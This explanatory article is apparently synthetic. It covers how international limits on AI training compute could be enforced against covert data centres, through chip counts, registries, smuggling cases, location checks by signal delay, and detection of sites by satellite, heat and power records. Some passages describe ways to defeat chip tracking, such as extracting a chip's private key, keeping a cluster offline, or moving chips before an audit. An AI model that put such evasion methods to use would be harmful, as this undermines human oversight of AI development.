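# Enforcing compute restrictions against covert AI training facilities

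## Compute limits and what it means to break one

A compute restriction is a rule that limits how much computing power anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence system. Several groups of researchers have proposed such rules, mostly because they fear that developers will build systems nobody can control. Developers train the most capable AI models in large buildings full of specialised chips, and the proposals rely on an authority being able to find the buildings and count the chips. This works less well when an owner keeps a building secret. A covert facility is a site with enough AI chips to break a restriction, whose owner has not declared it to the enforcing authority. The minimum size of such a site depends mainly on where the limit is set.

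### Why training needs a data centre

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them. The computer runs a batch of text through the model, measures how far the predictions were from the real text, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats with the next batch. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding decimal numbers, and each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per weight for every fragment of text the model processes. A model with 100 billion weights trained on two trillion fragments therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

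FLOP measures the amount of work in a computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip or cluster does that work. Analysts usually compare speeds to that of the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Newer chips are faster, so analysts convert a mixed cluster into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same capacity.

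At a realistic working rate, a single H100 would need about 79 years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips. Because these chips must keep exchanging updates to the model's weights, they are normally housed close together and connected by very fast cables, with enough power and cooling to run them all. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that AI companies were buying chips by the tens of thousands by the 2020s, and estimates that a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to construct. Newer training methods need much less communication between chips, which reduces but has not eliminated the need to house a large training run in a single large building.

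Regulators are interested in compute because it is one of the few properties of a future model that they can measure before the model exists. Models generally become more capable as developers add data, weights and training compute, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains. Testing the finished model would be more direct, but it comes late, and Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that tests for known dangers miss unknown ones. The usual instrument is a compute threshold, which is an amount of training compute or installed capacity above which a rule bans an activity or requires a licence or monitoring.

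Governments have already written such thresholds into law, though for milder purposes. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes those in President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. The order set thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a data centre's theoretical capacity. Developers who exceeded them had to file a report but could continue their work.

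### The limits on offer

The proposals that concern covert facilities go further and forbid training above a set limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which give specific figures. These four include *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt work towards superintelligence. The table gives the figures as Koopmanschap and Barten collected them.

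| Proposal | Training banned above | Oversight of training above | Speed banned above | Oversight of speed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for further training of existing models) | 10²² FLOP | no figure | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
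| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

The proposals are less uniform than they appear in the table. Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10²⁵ as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger higher scrutiny, rather than a ban. Koopmanschap helped to write both works, so his stricter reading may well reflect what the group intended. Koopmanschap and Barten class Aguirre's lower figures as licensing thresholds, but Aguirre asks developers only to report to a regulator. His upper limit of 10²⁷ also covers more than training. The definitions in *Keep the Future Human* include data preparation, fine-tuning and the operations a finished model performs to produce an answer, so a developer would reach the limit somewhat sooner than under a cap on training alone. His speed limit applies to how fast a model runs, not to the size of the facility.

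Scher and colleagues set the limit below the amount of compute companies had already used to train some models. They estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and they count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They write that they would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, and a low compute limit leaves room for error. Because many existing models are free to download, the draft does not try to recall them. It forbids training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP, to stop people from using an old model as a head start.

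The draft allows training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. The developer must hand over the code and an estimate of the total compute, and open the data to inspection. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing before it begins.

Someone can also violate the draft's rules without training a model. Any set of connected chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private person would exceed the limit by accident. Because keeping such a cluster anywhere else is itself a violation, an enforcer who finds one doesn't have to prove what its owner was computing. This matters a good deal if the chips were switched off before the enforcer found them.

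### From a limit to the size of a site

How large a cluster does it take to break a training limit? The arithmetic is short:

time = FLOP / (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a real training run achieves, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for an H100 and a utilisation of 40%. Each chip then delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and 1,000 chips deliver 4 × 10¹⁷. Dividing 10²⁴ by that gives 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The same sum for other clusters and limits gives these training times:

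| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years | centuries |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |

A stricter compute limit can be broken at a smaller site, which is harder to detect. Breaking a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year takes nearly 100,000 H100s, and building a site that size would be among a country's larger construction projects. Breaking a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time takes only about 80. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that open methods of detection work fairly well down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents and much worse below that. Even a run that broke the 10²⁴ limit in a month would need only about 1,000 H100s, a tenth of that threshold.

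A developer can also make up for having fewer chips by training for longer, which explains the limit on cluster size. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed, and 50% utilisation, which they call optimistic; under the assumptions in the table above, the times are 18 days and five years. Either way, someone who stays under the cluster limit can do a little unmonitored training, but a forbidden run would take years. They acknowledge that clusters this small will be hard to find. They chose 16 partly because a lower limit looked even harder to enforce, and they say it may have to drop to eight.

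These figures will change, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate held for two years, a capability that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10²³, and 110 H100s could produce it in a month, a job that once needed 1,000. A fixed limit would therefore permit more and more capable systems. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the threshold regularly, which would address this, but lowering the limit to keep pace would mean looking for ever smaller sites. Scher and colleagues want to slow the trend by restricting research into AI algorithms. This is much more intrusive than a limit on hardware, and they admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but a ban on large training runs alone would become harder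 to enforce every year.

### Three tasks for an enforcer

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control, and they divide enforcement into three tasks.

- Keep monitored chips within the rules, so that no declared site carries out a forbidden run.
- Keep new chips from going astray between the factory and a monitored site.
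- Find hidden capacity, meaning existing chips that nobody has declared.

Their main finding is that lowering the limit affects some enforcement tasks more than others. At a declared site, inspectors know where the chips are, and the operator can cut the power if every subtler method of checking fails. New chips come from a handful of factories, and governments can halt production if tracking fails. Both remedies are drastic, but they work about equally well whether the limit corresponds to 100,000 chips or to 100. The search for hidden capacity has no such fallback, and it becomes intractable first as the limit falls, because a smaller site leaves fewer traces and resembles more of the ordinary buildings around it.

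The tasks also depend on one another. If every new chip is accounted for, a hidden site can use only chips that already existed when the agreement began, so the search is one large job at the start. Otherwise, the search has to continue indefinitely.

This division is useful, but Koopmanschap and Barten are confident only that the first two tasks are technically feasible. They set aside questions of law and sovereignty, and they do not model how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. A host government usually controls the power supply, the police and the inspectors' visas, so shutting down a site is a dependable last resort against a company but much less dependable against a state that owns or shelters the company. If such a state broke the agreement openly, others could at least respond, which they cannot do when they don't know a facility exists. The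 draft by Scher and colleagues provides for responses that begin with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate.

### The law at the end of 2026

As of December 2026, no binding international cap on training compute appears to exist, and the US government opposes one. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, while President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China would like the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported.

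In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a dialogue, which Washington calls the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected it to cover testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgment in command, and a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. None of these subjects involves limits on training or inspection rights. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that even the incident channel would first require each government to set up a domestic system obliging companies to report incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share. The experts in that report did not expect the talks to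 reach comprehensive AI governance.

The firmer commitments between the United States and China concern the use of AI in war. In November 2024 they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the leaders had agreed to involve humans in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A state could honour both commitments and still train a model of any size. The United States' voluntary domestic accord also places no legal limit on anyone abroad.

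Washington restricts compute under its own law through export controls. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a rule it announced on 16 November requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule exempts companies based in the United States and is meant to stop Chinese firms from using the chips through data centres abroad. It controls who may receive chips but does not limit how much computing a lawful owner may do with them. The rule also bears on the prospects for a treaty. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in response, and Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

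## Counting chips to learn whether any are missing

An enforcer who knows how many AI chips exist and where each one went can tell, without first searching for a covert facility, whether enough chips are missing to equip one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends starting with the chips when the parties to an agreement are rival states.

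Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone can find every worrying data centre. Developers are learning to spread a training run over several sites, so 20 clusters of 5,000 H100s might do the work of one with 100,000. A cluster of 5,000 draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and Scher and Thiergart think a state that had the chips could hide each one. They also argue that counting chips measures what an agreement restricts more directly than finding buildings does. More than 80% of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI when they wrote, so inspectors who visited every large data centre would spend most of their time in irrelevant ones, some of which run classified government networks. Finally, fewer than 20 fabrication plants make the chips that matter, while hundreds or thousands of data centres are large enough to need a visit.

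Scher and Thiergart would still watch data-centre construction as a second check, and they think it may be enough on its own within a single country. Between rivals, they would have inspectors establish where every chip is on some starting date, then keep each one under watch with cameras or with a mechanism in the chip that reports its location. The sum is that of any stock-take:

missing chips = chips made − chips verifiably destroyed − chips seen at declared sites

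### From the factory to the rack

Koopmanschap and Barten base their case for tracking AI chips on how few companies can make advanced ones. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates almost all advanced processors. It prints the finest patterns on them with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each processor also needs stacks of very fast memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce them. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins processor and memory, and no other company offers it at a similar scale or with as few defects.

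At this end of the supply chain the records are good, and an auditor could check one company's against another's. For instance, if the memory makers sold more stacks than the declared processors need, someone would have to explain the difference. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today, and expect that one would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

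The count needs China's cooperation. Judged by the chips' rated speeds, China now gets more of its AI computing power from Huawei than from Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* attributes this to a pause in official Nvidia exports. Nvidia's sales records don't cover Huawei's chips, so somebody would have to audit the Chinese producers too.

After packaging, the manufacturer tests each chip and can give the working ones a unique identity. Nvidia and the other designers then sell many of their chips to companies that assemble them into servers. The assembler's customer may be a cloud company that installs the server, or a reseller that passes it on to another reseller. Each seller has a record of its own buyer, but nobody is required to combine the records into one history. Export and customs officials mostly have to rely on the destination the exporter declared.

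The last record is the operator's own inventory. An inspector could compare the serial numbers on the racks with the factory's list, which would show whether chips are missing from any site that lets inspectors in. Nvidia already makes some such visits after shipment.

### Where the records broke down

Smuggling into China is the best available test of these records, since American export controls already give companies a legal reason to know where their chips end up. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He said the company had complied with the law and that the diversion happened further along the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen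 Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

*Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that the Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China. That sum would buy 80,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each. A single site with that many H100s could reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the loosest of the proposed limits, in about a year. These are charges, not convictions, and only some of the chips may have been delivered, but the alleged quantity is large enough to matter under every proposal, including those that only very large sites could violate.

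In another case, Bloomberg reported finding servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H100, at a data centre in Shanghai. Gigabyte, the assembler, then confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, which it did not name, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Gigabyte's record was apparently correct, but it covered only the first sale. The shipment was looked up only after reporters found the servers, whereas a working registry would have raised an alarm when they left Malaysia. Malaysia's trade minister has since asked Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, so that his government can help prevent unauthorised re-exports.

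Site visits have also failed. Huang testified that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments, and that Nvidia's general counsel then put it on a no-sale list. Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and The Korea Times reports that the Justice Department is also investigating. A supplier can refuse further sales, but it can't force a customer to allow inspection of chips already sold. Even if Megaspeed did nothing wrong, any chips that nobody has been allowed to see should be counted as missing in a stock-take until somebody sees them.

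Congress has also considered paying people to report what the records don't show. The Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would reward and protect whistleblowers who report export violations to the Commerce Department, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

Most buyers of smuggled chips presumably want them for ordinary commercial work, and breaking an export rule is different from breaking a limit on training. But a covert facility could buy from the same resellers.

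### Twenty million chips and a remainder

Koopmanschap and Barten try to calculate how many AI chips are missing worldwide, using Epoch AI's estimates of how many chips companies have sold and who owns them.

| | Chips (millions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 20.2 | 100% |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 | 77.7% |
| Attributed to China as a group | 1.12 | 5.5% |
| Other owners, some small and some unknown | 3.36 | 16.6% |

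That leaves about 4.5 million chips without a named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s could perform 10²⁷ operations in about a month, so even that many would be enough to violate any of the proposed limits.

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million chips is probably in H100-equivalents, which are the wrong unit for a stock-take because an inspector in a warehouse counts physical chips. Epoch usually reports capacity in H100-equivalents, and an earlier release, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, put the world total at more than 15 million of them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision by that of an H100, so a million of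 Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million. The unit is useful for judging what a cluster could train, though ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that it ignores memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

Epoch also built its figures for a different purpose. It wanted to describe who controls the world's computing power, and it worked from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Several features of the method matter for enforcement:

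- Epoch traces chips to an owner and not to a place. Koopmanschap and Barten report that its separate survey of large data centres had located only 15% of the 20.2 million, or about three million.
- The owner is often not the user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, and Epoch assigns those chips to the cloud companies.
- The figures for China leave out smuggled chips. A chip that went from Malaysia to Shanghai presumably still counts as the property of its first buyer.
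- Sellers record a sale when the hardware reaches their immediate customer, which may be an assembler. Weeks or months can pass before the chip is running in a data centre. If factories shipped ten million chips a year, a delay of one month would mean that more than 800,000 were legitimately in transit at any time.

All of this makes the total uncertain, and even a small percentage of 20.2 million is many chips. The next table shows what an error in the count could hide, using the same speed assumptions as the training times in the previous section.

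| Error in the count | Chips it could hide | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 202,000 | 3.4 hours | 4.7 months |
| 0.1% | 20,200 | 34 hours | 4 years |
| 0.005% | 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |

An estimate based on company accounts would be excellent if it were within 1%, but it could still miss a cluster of about 200,000 chips. To rule out a site of 1,000 chips, which could break the strictest proposed limit within a month, the count would have to be accurate to one part in 20,000. No estimate from sales figures can be that precise. A registry could be, because it lists individual chips. If a registered chip goes missing, the enforcer knows its serial number and who had it last, and can ask that holder about it.

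A chip count can put an upper limit on the size of a hidden site. If 200,000 chips are missing, no covert facility has more than 200,000. But the count doesn't show where the missing chips are or whether they are in use. They could all be in one building, spread across 200 buildings of 1,000 each, waiting in a warehouse to be installed, or in a scrapyard.

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of a million is also weaker than a true upper bound. It assumes that chips with a known owner are not at a hidden site, which nobody has checked for most of them. A large company could own every chip that Epoch assigns to it and keep some at a site it hasn't declared. A smuggler could also buy chips from a traced owner without changing the untraced total. The bound would become reliable only if owners declared where their chips were and inspectors confirmed it, as Scher and Thiergart propose for the starting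 date.

### Checking where a chip is from a distance

Inspecting millions of chips in person is slow and expensive, so several proposals would have each chip prove roughly where it is by how quickly it answers a message. A trusted server in Singapore, for example, sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after two milliseconds, whatever sent it is within 200 kilometres of the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds by fibre. A cautious verifier would assume that the signal went by radio, which is about 50% faster, and allow for a larger distance.

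A quick reply proves that the responder is near, because a cheat can add delay but cannot remove it. A slow reply may come from a distant responder, but busy networks and indirect cable routes also cause delay. With servers in several places, the verifier can draw a circle around each one and see where the circles overlap. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but a circle with a 20-mile radius covers more than 3,000 square kilometres, so the method will not identify a building.

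Timing alone also can't show which machine replied. To make each chip identifiable, the manufacturer stores a private key in it, a secret number that is never supposed to leave the chip, and keeps a matching public key. The server sends a new random number each time, the chip combines it with the private key to produce a signature, and the server checks the signature with the public key. Only something that has the private key can produce a valid signature, and an old signature will fail the check because the random number has changed. A valid signature identifies the chip but doesn't show where it is. If the signature also arrives quickly, the verifier knows that the holder of that key is nearby.

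The weakness of this method is that the verifier locates only the key and assumes it is still inside the chip. Someone who extracted the key could put it in an ordinary computer near the server in Singapore, and that computer would reply correctly and promptly while the chip worked in another country. Scher and Thiergart call protecting the private key the main security issue for this method, and they assume the thief may be a well-resourced state. If every chip has its own key, the thief has to extract each one separately, which would be a real obstacle for a cluster of thousands of chips unless they shared a flaw that made extraction easy.

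A covert facility could also stay offline, so that its chips would not reply at all. The enforcer would then have to follow up the silent chips by other means, since some would be stolen and others broken or in storage. Some designs would discourage facilities from staying offline by making chips stop working unless their licence is renewed.

### What American law and Nvidia require so far

The United States is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to keep the act in the final version, according to people familiar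 with the matter cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that can reveal whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed periodic audits at the customer's site, certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips, and timed signals through a trusted server. These differ greatly in strength, and the department could choose the weakest. In a blog post, *Basic Problems with the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal experience, quotes the text that the committee passed in March and notes that any one mechanism would satisfy it. She objects that an owner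 who knows when a periodic audit is due can move chips beforehand. The department would also have a year to impose the requirement, and the text requires only techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's later conduct fits Foster's account better than the association's.

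On 30 November, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rule applies to neoclouds (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia had first offered the software as an optional service, and said then that its chips had no hardware tracking or kill switches.

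The customer installs a program that sends readings from its servers to a service that Nvidia runs. In a technical introduction from May 2026, Nvidia describes a daily check in which the chip signs measurements of its configuration with a certificate stored on the device. This check can show that a chip is genuine and its configuration unaltered, but the introduction doesn't explain how to establish where the chip is. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location from server readings and signal delay. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has given neither a starting date nor a precise method for verifying location in audits.

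Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000 chips, well under 1% of the world's stock. The signed check works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, not on the H100 and its contemporaries. The act's duty applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred abroad, so under a treaty it would give other governments no assurance about chips inside the United States. It also seems to leave out chips that are already abroad and stay where they are.

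## Finding a site by its buildings, heat and power use

A chip count can give an enforcer reason to suspect that a covert facility exists, but the enforcer still has to find the building. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a data centre must bring in a great deal of power and remove the same amount of heat, day and night. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW). The equipment that supplies this power and removes the heat is bulky, and much of it usually stands outdoors.

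Most of the published evidence is about sites whose owners do not try to disguise them. Concealment makes every method less reliable, so these results are a best case for the enforcer.

### Signs that show from outside

Construction is the easiest stage to see. Builders clear land, lay foundations, raise a steel frame and put on a roof, and a large project usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to opening. Satellites can photograph the site many times in that period without permission from anyone on the ground. The European Space Agency's free Sentinel-2 images have pixels ten metres across, which is too coarse to show a vehicle but fine enough to show a cleared field. Janosov used these images in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* to measure the loss of greenery, and detected construction at 19 sites.

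Identifying what is being built is harder. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an imagery analyst compares pictures of the Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates with announcements by its developer, Khazna. Khazna announced the 100 MW project in October 2024. A picture from the previous May already shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units, but these could have belonged to almost any project. The analyst knew to look there because of the later announcement.

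The analyst concludes that satellite images are better for tracking construction at known sites than for finding data centres from scratch. For example, Khazna reported in April 2025 that the steel structures at Ajman were complete, but images from August showed that part of the foundation was still bare.

Finished data halls and warehouses are both large buildings with flat, pale roofs. As a rule of thumb, analysts tell them apart by what is around the edges, where a warehouse has loading areas and trucks and a data centre has machinery. Smaller data centres may occupy existing commercial or industrial buildings, so there may be no construction to see.

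Scher and Thiergart think cooling equipment visible in satellite images may help distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings, but they doubt that such images can be used to tell AI data centres from other data centres. A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating water. From above, it looks like a large block with one or more fans, which can be several metres across. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air over coils of refrigerant and looks like a shipping container with many smaller fans on top.

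Images with 50-centimetre pixels show most of this equipment, but counting a chiller's fans requires pixels of 30 centimetres or smaller. Commercial images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so covering China once would cost more than $140 million even at the lowest price. A searcher without its own satellites would do better to look for new construction in the free images and then buy sharp images of the candidate sites.

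Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices also have chillers, and some data centres have no visible cooling. Amazon's standard data centre building has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips give off more heat in less space.

Enforcers can use thermal cameras to look for a data centre's heat. Most buildings warm up by day and cool down at night, but Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures because its chips and cooling run constantly. They think enforcers could have this method ready in less than a year. The sensors are improving. In March 2026, the commercial provider SatVu launched a thermal satellite with pixels as small as 3.5 metres. An analyst at the Federation of American Scientists expects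 useful signs of a data centre to show up at that resolution, but leaves testing this to future research. Epoch sometimes uses thermal video from drones, mainly to learn when a known site has started operating.

Satellites can take thermal images without anyone's consent, whereas drones need access to the airspace. Thermal images can indicate whether the machines are running, which an ordinary photograph of a chiller cannot. A covert facility that is switched off when the satellite passes would give off little heat. Factories that run around the clock and data centres that only host websites also stay warm, so heat alone does not identify an AI training facility.

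Electrical equipment is another clue. A large site normally needs a substation to reduce the grid's high voltage to a level the building can use. In the United States the substation is usually an open concrete lot full of steel frames and transformers, but in China and the Emirates it is often inside a building. Backup diesel generators stand in rows beside the data hall. Neither is conclusive, since hospitals and factories also keep backup generators and a substation may serve neighbouring buildings.

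Generators also appear in permit records. They pollute the air when they run, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit, and the application often gives the number of generators and the power of each. Many American local governments put these documents online. Elsewhere, the documents may not exist, or an enforcer may need the authorities to provide them.

Photographs and permits are most useful together. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, a data centre that the AI company xAI had built in Memphis, although the permits available to the company covered only 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. Outside monitoring succeeded in this case, but the site's location was already publicly known.

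Mauricio Baker and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a data centre contains many specialised components besides its chips, so suppliers' public statements and private documents could help reveal a hidden one. A treaty could require suppliers to report large orders, but only suppliers in member states.

The last sign is electricity demand that stays high and fairly flat through the day and night, unlike an office's, which is much higher at midday than at midnight. A data centre's demand still varies somewhat because chips are sometimes idle or need maintenance, and Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity. A utility could search its records for customers with this pattern, but it would also find aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US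 government count of 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, the largest drawing up to 500 MW.

Power records depend on the utility's cooperation more than any other sign does. A government that is sheltering a covert facility is unlikely to let foreigners see them. A site that generates its own power might not appear in the records, though its turbines would be visible from above, as they were in Memphis.

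### How Epoch AI locates data centres

The best public demonstration of these methods is the Frontier Data Centers hub, which Epoch AI launched in November 2025 to map the world's large AI data centres. Epoch has no authority to inspect sites and works almost entirely from public or commercially available sources.

Researchers usually start by collecting company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other groups' databases, then look for the site in satellite images. For example, they learned from the New York Times that Amazon was building somewhere in Mississippi. After reading that some of the data centres were in Madison County, they scanned images of the county for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. They also find sites by accident. While looking for one of Meta's buildings in an Ohio business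 park, they came across others that belonged to Amazon and Microsoft.

If the pictures aren't enough, the researchers search for permits, which may contain an address, blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. The name doesn't always show who is behind the project. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* notes that developers often work through obscure holding companies for as long as they can, and that Meta used one called Wildcat LLC. Cleanview sells data on energy projects, so it has some interest in making the search sound difficult, but Epoch also reports that the companies often keep their rental deals secret.

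Epoch then estimates how much computing the site can do. It starts with the IT power, meaning the electricity that goes to the computers and not to cooling or lighting:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. To estimate the capacity of one cooling unit, Epoch compared the specifications of hundreds of products and found that a unit's type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans predict capacity well.

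A satellite image of a Google building in Omaha, for example, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model gives the towers a combined cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building states how much water the towers can handle, which converts to about 212 MW. Epoch assumes that a Google site at its peak draws 1.2 times as much power as its computers alone, and that its cooling capacity lies between the computers' power draw and the whole site's. The computers would therefore draw between 175 and 210 MW.

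The agreement in Omaha is unusually close. Epoch estimates that 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment causes much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

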